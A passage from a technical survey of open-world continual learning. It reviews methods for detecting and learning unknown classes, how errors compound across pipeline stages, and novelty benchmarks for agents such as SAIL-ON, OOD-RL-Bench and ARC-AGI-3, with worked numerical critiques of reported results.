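| MORE without updates, energy and distance | 69.1 / 80.4 | 65.9 / 78.8 | 60.6 / 86.7 | 60.0 / 84.2 |
| BUILD, energy and distance | 73.5 / 81.0 | 69.0 / 78.4 | 66.3 / 87.3 | 64.6 / 85.8 |

*Final accuracy / AUROC on classes of later tasks, in percent.*

BUILD did about as well as MORE on CIFAR-100 and better on TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet with five tasks, its AUROC was six points higher when each method used its preferred score, but only 0.6 points higher when both used energy with the distance factor. Most of the six-point gain therefore came from changing the score. The case for removing the buffer is that performance suffers little and training is much faster, with BUILD taking less than half as long as MORE.

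BUILD's weakness is forgetting. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, its accuracy on old tasks fell by an average of 8.6 points after it first learned them, compared with 3.1 points for MORE without updates. BUILD doesn't retrain its old heads and protects the neurons they use, so the likely cause is poor task prediction, with newer heads giving high scores to images from old tasks.

The choice of score can matter far more than the buffer. With plain energy as the score, MORE's final accuracy on the same ten tasks was 4.7%, while BUILD's was 69.4%. This may be because training MORE's heads to reject other tasks leaves their energies on different scales, as in the example of the two models with perfect AUROCs.

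All of BUILD's unknowns are classes from later tasks of the same dataset. Gupta and colleagues call these unknowns "far" and call classes from other tasks already learned "near". The labels depend only on whether the learner has already been taught the class, not on how closely it resembles the known classes. The high AUROCs on TinyImageNet therefore don't show how BUILD would handle unknowns chosen to be hard, or images from another source.

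### Two-sample tests instead of a threshold

A working system has to accept or reject each input. Liu, Zhao and Guo (2025), in *H2ST*, replace the usual threshold with a statistical test of whether new inputs and stored images come from the same distribution. For each learned task in turn, their method proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the features of the new input and of a stored image from the task.
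2. Have a small classifier guess which of the two is new, then train it on the correct answer.
3. Count how many of its guesses were right over the last w rounds, and calculate a confidence interval for its true accuracy.
4. If the interval includes 50%, the classifier can't reliably tell new from stored, so accept the input as part of this task and stop.
5. Otherwise, go on to the next task. If every task rejects the input, label it unknown.

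With w = 10, there are 20 guesses. The task accepts the input if 14 are right (95% interval 46% to 88%) but rejects it if 15 are right (51% to 91%). With ten equally common tasks, stopping early reduces the average number of tests for a known input from ten to 5.5, but an unknown input still has to go through all ten.

The method replaces one setting with two that someone still has to choose, the confidence level and w. These are easier to interpret than a threshold on energy, but they don't directly set the share of unknown inputs that pass. Suppose the small classifier correctly distinguishes an unknown class from stored images 60% of the time. If its guesses are independent, a test with 20 guesses rejects that class only about 13% of the time, and one with 200 guesses about 79% of the time. An unknown class that closely resembles a known one will usually pass unless w is large.

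A large w makes the decision about one input depend on many earlier ones. This suits a camera whose surroundings change and stay changed, but works much less well for a stream in which known and unknown inputs alternate. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, designed their methods to judge each image by itself. H2ST also still needs a replay buffer.

Liu and colleagues criticise the earlier theory for using detection only to tell learned tasks apart. Their own setting includes inputs from outside all the learned tasks and allows tasks to share labels. In their example, a medical system learns to classify lung X-rays and then liver scans, and both tasks have a class called "normal". The earlier theorem requires separate classes, so "normal lung" and "normal liver" would have to count as different classes. Liu and colleagues report that H2ST detects outside inputs better than existing methods, and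 that testing tasks in sequence works better and takes less computation than running a separate test for every task.

### Class averages that don't go out of date

Another way to make scores comparable across tasks is to measure them all in one fixed feature space. Momeni and colleagues do this with Analytic Neural Collapse (AnaNC), their method for a frozen pretrained network. In neural collapse, which occurs late in ordinary training when the loss is close to zero, the features of each class gather at the class average and the classifier's weights line up with those averages. The classifier then assigns an image to the class with the nearest average, and a large distance from all the averages suggests an unknown class.

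A continual learner normally doesn't reach this state because each new task disturbs the features of the old ones. AnaNC calculates the collapsed arrangement directly, without gradient training, so later tasks have nothing to overwrite. *AnaCP* (2025), by the same three researchers, took a similar approach to classification and builds on earlier work that combined a frozen network with a classifier calculated by formula.

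Because this design keeps its features fixed, the class averages can't become outdated the way they probably did for the Mahalanobis detector in Gupta, Balia and colleagues' benchmark. It also measures every class in the same space, which avoids the problem other learners have with task heads whose scores are on different scales.

Unlike the 2022 theory paper, the work on AnaNC also addresses inputs from outside the learned tasks, and it reports better classification and detection than earlier methods. But collapse describes images of known classes, so an image of an untaught class will be far from those classes' averages only if the pretrained network already separates it from them.

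## Detecting unknown classes and then learning them

Rejecting an unknown input is only the first step in the cycle that Zhu and colleagues describe. The system then sorts the rejected inputs into new classes and learns those classes without forgetting the old ones, and the cycle repeats with a larger set of known classes. Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so a detector's mistakes can end up in the learner's training data. Most published tests don't measure this effect, because they supply correct labels for the new classes regardless of what the detector did.

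### Open-world recognition

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, gave the first formal definition of the cycle. A system needs three parts:

1. a recognition function with a novelty detector, which assigns each input to a known class or labels it unknown;
2. a labelling process, which turns the unknown inputs into labelled examples of new classes;
3. an incremental learning function, which adds the new classes without retraining the whole system.

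Ideally all three would be automatic, but Bendale and Boult assume that a person does the labelling.

Their algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier (NNO), extends the nearest class mean classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closest average features. Like a prototypical network, that classifier turns distances into probabilities with a softmax, which hides how far away the image is. NNO uses this score instead:

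score for a class = C × (1 − distance to the class average / τ)

C is a positive constant that doesn't affect the decision. If τ is 4, an image at distance 3 has a positive score and one at distance 10 has a negative score. NNO rejects an image that has no positive score for any class, so each class in effect occupies a ball of radius τ. To learn a new class, NNO averages the class's labelled images and adds another ball. The features stay fixed, so NNO avoids the forgetting that affects a continually trained network.

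Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on scores of this kind can reduce open space risk, the measure introduced by Scheirer and colleagues, to zero. They also warn that such a strict threshold may leave the system barely able or unable to recognise new images of known classes.

Their protocol divides 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 to learn and 500 that stay unknown. In one experiment, the system starts with 50 classes and grows to 200 in steps of 50. In another, it starts with 200 and grows to 500 in steps of 100. Each test covers all the classes learned so far plus 100, 200 or 500 unknown ones. The proposed measure adds two error rates:

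open-world error = share of known images misclassified or rejected + share of unknown images accepted

A system that rejects every image has an error of 1, and so does a system that classifies every known image correctly but accepts every unknown one. This is a good reason to report the two parts of the error separately.

With 500 known and 500 unknown classes, NNO improved on the nearest class mean classifier by almost 74%, apparently a relative gain in accuracy. The older classifier never rejects anything, so it got every unknown image wrong and was easy to beat. In a smaller experiment, it could reject images using a threshold on its softmax probability, but it did about as badly as before. That result is better evidence for NNO's distance-based score than the 74% gain.

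NNO keeps the same threshold τ however many classes it learns, although each new ball enlarges the region in which it accepts images. *Online Open World Recognition* (2016) updates the threshold and the distance measure as classes arrive, and *Boosting Deep Open World Recognition by Clustering* (2020) learns a separate threshold for each class.

A more serious limitation is that NNO is never taught the 500 unknown classes. It learns classes from the other half of the data, with correct labels for all their training images, including any it would have failed to reject. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) objects that early open-world tests provided labels "for ALL unknowns, not just those detected", which made performance look unrealistically good. *Continual Novelty Detection* (2021) adds that the few open-world studies of the time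 didn't properly validate detection or adequately address forgetting.

### BOWL

Mundt, who had criticised continual learning benchmarks for leaving out unknown inputs, later helped to design a learner that filters its own training data. Kamath, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *BOWLL*, present this learner, also known as BOWL, as a simple baseline for the whole field. It relies on batch normalisation layers, which most image networks already contain. Such a layer rescales the values that pass through it, using a running mean and variance from training. These statistics amount to a rough summary of the known data. When new data arrives, BOWL takes these steps:

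1. **Recreate old data.** Start from random noise and adjust it until the network assigns it to an old class and its internal values match the stored statistics.
2. **Filter.** Compare each small batch of new images with the stored statistics and discard the batch if it is too unusual.
3. **Query.** Among the remaining images, choose those that look novel to the network but still resemble the rest of the pool, and obtain their labels.
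4. **Store.** Put them in a replay buffer of 5,000 images, in place of the least informative ones.
5. **Train.** Use the buffer and the recreated images, then return to step 3 until the pool is empty.

The filter's score rises as an input becomes more unusual, the reverse of the detection scores above. If η is the squared distance of d internal values from their means, in units of their variances, then

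outlier score = η − d × ln η

With d = 10, the score is lowest, at −13.0, when η is 10, the average for known data. It rises to 3.1 when η is 40 and to 1.0 when η is 1. The score includes a logarithm because plain distance failed to detect outliers that produced unusually small internal values.

In one experiment, the network learned handwritten digits, then house numbers, then a mixture of digit collections. BOWL reached 88.5% accuracy with only about 8,500 images entering its buffer, while ordinary training on all 158,000 images in sequence reached 89.7%. However, all three datasets contain the same ten digits, so the experiment tests covariate shift rather than the learning of new classes.

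New classes do arrive in Split CIFAR-10, which has five tasks of two classes each. Kamath and colleagues removed one part of BOWL at a time:

| Version | Accuracy after the last task | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 62.7% | −15.1 points |
| Without the filter | 58.3% | −31.4 points |
| Without active querying | 50.6% | −41.0 points |
| Without protection against forgetting | 19.5% | −69.0 points |

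The filter's 4.4-point effect on accuracy is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is 5.6 points for the complete version. The reduction in forgetting is more convincing.

BOWL also outperformed the other methods when Kamath and colleagues mixed clean images from ten ImageNet classes and noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images into the training data. NNO sends the images its detector rejects to a person for labelling, whereas BOWL discards rejected images and looks for new classes among those that pass its filter. Kamath and colleagues reason that a very unusual input may be noise and not worth learning. Like Mundt and colleagues' upper limit on outlier probability, discarding such inputs risks preventing a completely new class from ever reaching the labelling step.

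The contaminated test doesn't measure this risk. The filter has to accept new CIFAR-10 classes and discard ImageNet classes, though the network has been taught neither. In ImageNet's usual numbering, the ten ImageNet classes are seven kinds of fish and three kinds of bird, and "bird" is one of the CIFAR-10 classes BOWL learns first. The filter is therefore supposed to discard pictures of hens but keep pictures of other birds. The results show that filtering helps on this mixture, but they don't show what share of each new class the filter discards.

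### A few labels per class and unknowns in the test

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data*, study what they call open-world few-shot continual learning. The learner has plenty of data only for its first task. Each later task provides five labelled images per class, and the test may include images of unknown classes. The learner has to retain all the classes it learns, unlike in few-shot open-set recognition, where classes are discarded after each episode.

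The bird dataset, CUB-200, has 100 classes in the first task and ten more in each of ten later tasks. miniImageNet has 60 classes in the first task and five more in each of eight later tasks. The method, OFCL, works as follows:

1. A pretrained network computes an image's features. OFCL adds a few learned vectors, called tokens, which it selects from a stored bank to suit the image.
2. Each known class gets a hypersphere, with a centre and a learned radius. Training pulls images of the class inside the sphere and pushes other images beyond it by a margin.
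3. At test time, OFCL finds the closest centre and accepts the image if it lies within that sphere's radius.
4. Rejected images that lie close together form groups. Each group gets an invented label and a sphere of its own, while isolated images count as noise.
5. If a class taught later has a sphere that overlaps one of these groups, OFCL merges the two, and the unknown class becomes known.

Step 3 is similar to NNO's rule but uses a separate radius for each class. The paper also describes a rule that accepts an image if it lies inside any sphere, which can give a different answer. Suppose two spheres have radii of 2 and 4, and an image is 3 from the first centre and 3.5 from the second. The image lies inside the larger sphere, but step 3 rejects it because it compares the image only with the smaller sphere, whose centre is nearer.

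| Measure | Birds, OFCL | Birds, best other method | miniImageNet, OFCL | miniImageNet, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 69.7% | 61.3% | 76.2% | 59.6% |
| False positive rate | 70.0% | 92.4% | 71.3% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy after the last task | 68.9% | 64.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |

*The best other method differs from row to row.*

OFCL leads on every measure, but its detection is still weak. Its false positive rate is about 70%, which is high whether the false positives are unknown images accepted or known images rejected. The paper doesn't specify which. The accuracies are also hard to interpret. In tests that removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, Li, Wang and colleagues report that the complete version was 63.8% accurate on birds and 65.2% on miniImageNet. The miniImageNet figure is 22 points below the one in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain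 the gap.

No earlier method covered the whole problem, so they tested the detection of unknowns and the classification of known images separately. Neither test measures steps 4 and 5, in which unknown classes become known. Each new task supplies its labels regardless of what OFCL rejected earlier, so the learner could do well in both tests even if its groups were meaningless. The removal experiment doesn't show whether the groups are meaningful, because it removed them together with the spheres of the known classes.

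Li, Lai and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, argue in *Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer* that detecting unknown classes and classifying known ones affect each other. In their example, a robot learns golden retrievers as "dog" and correctly rejects a wolf. After it also learns Labradors as "dog", the class becomes broader and the robot mistakes the wolf for a dog. They compared the class scores of four continual learners in settings where known classes, unknown images, or both reappeared in later tasks. The learners tended to assign unknown images to known classes, and changes in the known classes made the problem harder. The evidence is mainly plots of these scores, so it supports the link but doesn't measure its size.

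### Two halves of a system

The separation is even clearer in a student class project by Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), *Open Horizons*, which uses CIFAR-10 for both rejection and few-shot learning. For rejection, six classes are known and four unknown, and the pretrained networks stay frozen. With the energy score, AUROC was 64.6% for ResNet-50 and 87.5% for CLIP. Rejecting 95% of the unknown images with CLIP meant rejecting 37.6% of the known ones as well. (The paper calls this figure FPR@95, but it reverses the usual roles of known and unknown images.)

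For few-shot learning, a partly frozen ResNet-50 learns seven of the ten classes and then adds the other three, one at a time. With ten labelled images per new class, the best method, ConCM, correctly classified 84.7% of images from all ten classes. A baseline that never learned the new classes scored 43.0%.

Much of that difference comes from the original seven classes. The baseline classified 61.4% of their images correctly, compared with 94.2% for ConCM's network before it added any classes. That network would have scored about 66% on the full test without learning the new classes (70% of 94.2%), so adding them gained about 19 points, not 42. By the same calculation, SPPR, another method in the comparison, started from 52%. It scored 47.3% with one image per class and 53.5% with five, so it gained almost nothing overall.

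The two halves do not test a single system. They use different known classes and different networks, and CLIP, which was best at rejection, was never required to learn a new class. Bhatti and colleagues list combining the two halves as future work.

### How errors compound

Suppose 100 images of a new class arrive. The detector rejects 60 of them as unknown and mistakes the other 40 for known classes. A clustering method then puts 80% of the rejected images in the right group, so only 48 images enter training with the right label and 12 enter with a wrong one.

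Tests of the separate stages might report 60% rejection, 80% correct grouping, and 90% accuracy for a learner trained on all 100 images with correct labels. When the stages are combined, the learner would receive only 60 of those images, 48 grouped correctly and 12 incorrectly. The separate tests don't measure how accurate it would be after training on that set.

The separate figures also leave out known images that the detector rejects by mistake. If 900 known images are mixed with the 100 new ones and the detector wrongly rejects 5% of them, it passes on 45 known images along with the 60 new ones. About 43% of the rejected images then belong to known classes. A clustering test that uses only new classes doesn't include these mistakes.

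The 60 rejected images are also a biased sample. If the new class is wolves, the detector is most likely to miss those that look like dogs, so the learner trains mainly on wolves that are easy to tell from dogs. A system that also trains on the images it accepts would learn the other 40 as dogs. Zhu and colleagues warn that mapping unknown inputs onto known classes in this way leads to forgetting when the system later learns new classes.

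Two systems that supply the same number of correctly labeled images for training could still perform quite differently. A detector that rejects 80 images, followed by a clustering method that groups 60% of them correctly, also delivers 48 correct labels, but with 32 wrong ones instead of 12. Wrong labels corrupt the training set, whereas missed images make it smaller.

A person who labels the rejected images can correct the 12 misgrouped ones and return the 45 known images to their classes, which leaves 60 good examples of the new class. But that person never sees the 40 images that the detector accepted. Kim and colleagues think people are generally needed, both to name new classes and to check the detector, because any detection error carries over into learning. They add that class boundaries can be subjective, so even a perfect clustering method might not find the classes a user wants.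 *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) still assumes that an outside annotator labels the unknown objects its system finds. *Knowledge is Never Enough* (2019) uses images from the web to reduce human work.

Systems without human labels can at least limit when they create new classes. The method in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* stores rejected images until it has enough to cluster. It turns a cluster into a new class only if the cluster is large enough and passes a quality check based on how widely its members spread. The other images stay in storage. This should reduce the number of wrong labels, but it should also make the system learn rare classes late or not at all.

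### All stages in one test

*OpenHAIV* (Xiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lets errors accumulate across detection, clustering and learning. The network first learns 94 of 189 classes of aerial and satellite images with labels, then receives unlabelled images from both those classes and the 95 new ones. A detector picks out the images it classifies as unknown, a clustering method such as k-means groups them, and a class-incremental learner trains on the groups as if they were labelled classes. K-means requires the number of groups in advance, which wouldn't normally be known in real use.

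The next table combines three detectors with three learners. The learners are LwF and iCaRL, which appeared in earlier comparisons, and EWC, which limits changes to the weights that matter most for old classes.

| Detector | Detector's accuracy, known / unknown images | LwF | EWC | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 91.2% / 55.0% | 42.1% | 28.9% | 50.3% |
| Maximum logit | 90.6% / 63.9% | 44.1% | 29.8% | 51.3% |
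| ViM | 93.5% / 60.0% | 43.5% | 31.3% | 33.8% |

*The last three columns show accuracy on all 189 classes after the second stage.*

Before the second stage, the network correctly classified 91.3% of images from the first 94 classes. If the test had equal numbers of images per class, the network would still have scored about 45% overall without learning anything from the new data, and seven of the nine systems scored below that. The best system scored 51.3%. If it had forgotten none of the old classes, it would have been right on only about 12% of images from the new ones. If it had forgotten some, it must have done better than that on the new classes, but the overall accuracy doesn't show which happened.

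Xiang and colleagues attribute the decline to noise in the newly found classes. This is plausible because the detectors handled only 55% to 64% of unknown images correctly, but forgetting and poor clustering could have the same effect, and the paper doesn't score the clusters separately. The detectors' accuracy also didn't predict the final results. ViM was the most accurate on known images and ranked in the middle on unknown ones, yet iCaRL had its worst result with ViM, by more than 16 points, and EWC had its best. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

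Repeating the second stage with three sets of labels would help to separate the causes of error. The first learner would get correct labels for all the new images, the second would get correct labels for only the rejected images, and the third would get the cluster labels. In the example of 100 images, they would train on 100 correct examples, 60 correct examples, and 48 correct plus 12 wrong ones. The drop from the first learner to the second would measure the effect of missed detections, and the drop from the second to the third would measure the effect of grouping images without a person. Reporting the first learner's results separately for old and new classes would show how much it forgets even when every label is right.

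## Novelty introduced while an agent is acting

In nearly all the tests described so far, the learner's answer has no effect on the next input. A classifier that mistakes a wolf for a dog gets the same next picture as one that doesn't. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, chooses actions that change its surroundings, so one mistake can lead it into situations it would otherwise have avoided. The surroundings can also change partway through a run, and an experimenter can then measure how long the agent takes to notice and how well it performs afterwards.

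An agent can detect a change without being able to cope with it, or the reverse. A robot may detect that a door no longer opens but have no other way out of the room. Another may leave by a different route out of habit, without detecting that the door has changed.

### SAIL-ON

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) created a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) to study both abilities. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the programme studies novelty that violates an agent's implicit or explicit assumptions about the world, including other agents. Some teams built test environments and ways to change them, and the others built agents meant to detect, characterise and accommodate a change. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues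 (2023) planned to measure the same three abilities in military settings.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), which presents one of the competing agents, describes the trials in one of the test environments, the board game Monopoly. An independent evaluator had each agent play 100 games in a row against three standard opponents. During one of those games, the evaluator introduced a change that lasted for the rest of the trial. The agent had to work out for itself whether and when the change had occurred.

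The evaluators also hid the nature of the changes from the agents' developers. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) explains that they did not publish the program that generated the test novelties. A change could also vary from game to game. For example, a loaded die might favour a different number each time. Developers were not supposed to exploit clues in the software, such as unfamiliar variable names, but this rule relied at least partly on trust. The evaluators occasionally released a few used novelties to help teams improve. Once developers could train on these, they became known unknowns, so only the unreleased novelties still tested agents on unknown unknowns.

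A working group sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. In Monopoly, a seven-sided die would be a new object, an opponent who refuses every trade would be a new agent, and a prize for owning the most stations would be a new goal. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, lists "environments" instead of rules. Each of the working group's levels has easy, medium and hard grades, which cover both detecting a novelty and accommodating it, so a change that is easy to notice but hard to cope with doesn't fit neatly into one grade.

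### Delay and recovery

*NovPhy* measures detection by the share of trials in which the agent correctly detects the change and by the detection delay. A detection is correct if the agent raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it. The delay is the number of changed games the agent plays before raising an alarm.

Suppose the rules change at game 41. If an agent first raises an alarm at game 45, it has detected the change correctly, with a delay of four games. If it raises an alarm at game 12, it fails the trial, even if it raises another at game 41. If early alarms didn't fail the trial, an agent could get a delay of zero by raising an alarm in every game.

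Recovery also needs two measures, the agent's final performance and its average performance since the change. Suppose the agent wins 75% of games before the change, 30% of the first 20 games after it, and 70% of the next 40. Its final win rate of 70% shows that it recovered almost completely. Its average of 57% over all 60 games after the change also reflects how long the recovery took. *NovPhy* makes the same distinction, using the pass rate an agent eventually reaches and the area under its success curve.

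The Monopoly evaluation used the percentage change in win rate from before the novelty to after it. This measure can favour weak agents. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% loses a quarter of its wins, so it scores worse than an agent that stays at 40%, even though it is still the better player.

### Results in Monopoly

The published Monopoly results cover three types of change: new classes of things, new attributes of existing things, and new ways of representing them. The table compares the agent with its best competitor.

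| Change | Changes detected, agent / competitor | Games won, agent / competitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% / 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40.0% / 20.0% | 71.1% / 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 46.7% / 20.0% | 64.9% / 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48.0% / 24.0% | 28.9% / 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3% / 80.0% | 70.5% / 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0% / 90.0% | 94.4% / 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0% / 20.0% | 61.5% / 46.2% |
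| Representation, easy | 52.0% / 3.3% | 75.0% / 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 32.0% / 13.3% | 78.1% / 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32.0% / 20.0% | 81.6% / 67.7% |

The agent detected at least as many changes as its competitor in every row, but detecting a change did not guarantee that it recovered. It detected hard class changes slightly more often than easy ones, yet its win rate fell to 28.9%, close to the 25% expected with four equally good players. The competitor detected half as many of the hard class changes but won 43.2% of its games.

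With medium attribute changes, the agent won 94.4% of its games, well above its normal rate, probably because the change made the game easier for it. A win rate therefore reflects both the change itself and the agent's response to it, and the table doesn't separate the two. Running the same agent on the changed games with its adaptation switched off could separate them. If it still won 94% of the time, adaptation would not explain the high win rate. The table also leaves out false alarms and detection delay, which makes the detection figures hard to judge.

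### Faults in a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a more recent benchmark, examines detection in much greater detail but leaves out recovery. It uses LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none. The agent learned to land through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. At each step it receives eight numbers, including its position, speed and tilt.

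Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights. They then tested each detector on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of anomaly, which began at step 166 of up to 500. The detectors were:

- Mahalanobis distance and kernel density, which measure how unusual the data at a step are;
- time-series features, which summarise a window of recent steps;
- an autoencoder, which measures how badly a network reconstructs its input;
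- PEDM, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, then measures the error;
- ensemble disagreement, which measures how far several such predictions differ;
- cumulative sum, which adds up deviations over time;
- Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart.

The next table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each anomaly. False alarms are the share of normal steps that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of anomalous steps. This swaps the roles of normal and anomalous steps in the usual FPR95. Delay is measured in steps and uses a different threshold, set from normal flights alone. A delay of 334, the maximum, means the detector never raised an alarm.

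| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 69.7% | 84.6% | 322.8 |
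| Stuck engine control* | Kernel density | 91.9% | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Scaled movement* | PEDM | 92.7% | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Scaled movement, main engine only* | PEDM | 63.6% | 87.6% | 334.0 |
| Gradually scaled movement* | PEDM | 86.9% | 48.7% | 326.1 |

*Mittag and colleagues applied the anomalies marked with an asterisk during the flight and edited the others into recordings afterwards.*

The easy anomalies produce readings, or sequences of readings, that rarely occur in normal flights. Delayed readings are harder to detect because each is a real reading from up to ten steps earlier. The hardest anomaly changes the craft's movement only when the main engine fires, so a detector has to predict how the craft should respond to that engine. Even PEDM, which takes the action into account, did only moderately better than guessing.

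Difficulty also depends on the size of the change. PEDM's AUROC for scaled movement was 60.8% when each movement was 15% larger than normal and 92.7% when it was 2.2 times the normal size. The table contains only the second figure.

In the five edited recordings, the agent never reacts to the anomaly, because it had correct readings during the flight. A real lander with noisy sensors would steer differently and might crash, which could make the fault easier to detect but also more harmful. In the four live tests, a detector can respond to the consequences of a fault rather than the fault itself. Kernel density may have detected the stuck control mainly because the craft ended up in unusual positions, and by then it may be too late to recover.

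Tests of this kind can also mislead when a detector's scores change over time even without an anomaly. Mittag and colleagues first compared steps before the anomaly with steps after it, and Lyapunov divergence had an average AUROC of 90.1%. But its scores tended to rise late in normal flights too, separating early steps from late ones with an AUROC of 81.2%. When they compared anomalous steps with the same steps of normal flights, its average AUROC fell to 53.9%.

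### Good ranking and late alarms

PEDM had the highest average AUROC, at 87.4%, but the longest average delay, at 272 steps. It raised an alarm only when a step scored higher than every step in a separate set of normal data, so anomalous steps often scored above their normal counterparts without triggering an alarm. Time-series features had an average AUROC of 83.9% and an average delay of 49 steps. On scaled movement, they raised the alarm after 27 steps on average, compared with 297 for PEDM, and their AUROC was less than three points lower. They would be the better choice for a lander that has to switch to a safe controller in time.

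A short delay is weak evidence by itself, however, because the benchmark counts the first alarm after the change even if the detector had already raised false ones. A detector that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would have an average delay of about 96 steps, and seven of the eight detectors were slower than that. On the hardest anomaly, cumulative sum had the shortest delay, 146 steps, but its AUROC was 47%, so many of its alarms were probably accidental. Such a detector would score poorly under SAIL-ON's rule, which counts a trial as correct only if there was no alarm before the change.

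All these results come from one trained agent in one simulation. The agent also never learns from the anomalies, so the benchmark can't measure recovery.

### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It has to discover what the actions do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

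Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for a competition. The foundation made the private games different from the public ones because it suspected that models had trained on many tasks resembling its earlier tests. In one case, Gemini 3 correctly used those tests' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. The designers also checked that no short program could solve two of the new games at once. This makes the games different from one another, but it can't guarantee that a model has never trained on anything similar.

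Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them completed. The statement that humans can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that every person can. The number of actions people needed sets the standard for scoring:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions / agent's actions)²

The human figure is the median among people who completed the level, and an unfinished level scores zero. The equation shown here is the official scorer's version, as given in *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing the games. The foundation's own equation applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring. Later levels count for more, so the weights in a five-level game are 1 to 5. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

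Suppose an agent matches the human figure on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 4, and fails level 5. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 0, so its game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 37%

although it completed four of the five levels. Actions spent exploring count as much as those spent carrying out a plan, so the score rewards fast learning as well as eventual success. In this respect it resembles the average win rate after a change more than the final one.

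### From under 1% to 100%

At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. An agent could reach that average by completing, at human speed, only the first level of one five-level game out of every 13 games. By November, the games were nearly or completely solved, depending on the setup.

| Month, 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
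| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |

The figures up to September come from the foundation's paper, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its page on *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The exception is GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3%, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes to OpenAI's own test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one figure per model, apparently the best from either setup. The table's later standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) gives the lower of the two standard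 scores for Claude Fable 5.2.

The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted one keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had argued for these features in July. (A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so those two figures may come from different sets of games.)

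Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on the reasoning setting, and at least 96.7% at every setting on the adapted one. With the adapted setup and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models under identical conditions. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, who also remember their earlier reasoning. It differs from software built around particular games. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

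### Adapting without reporting novelty

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent adapts to a new environment, not whether it can report that something is new. Every game is unfamiliar from the first move, so an agent that labelled everything as new would always be right. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% therefore doesn't show whether it would notice if a tool it had used for hours began to behave slightly differently.

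The games' designers could run such a test by letting an agent complete three levels, secretly changing one rule in half of the runs, and asking the agent in every run to report any change. The unchanged runs would reveal false alarms. Comparing the agent's extra actions with those of an agent told about the change in advance would show how many of those actions came from failing to notice it.

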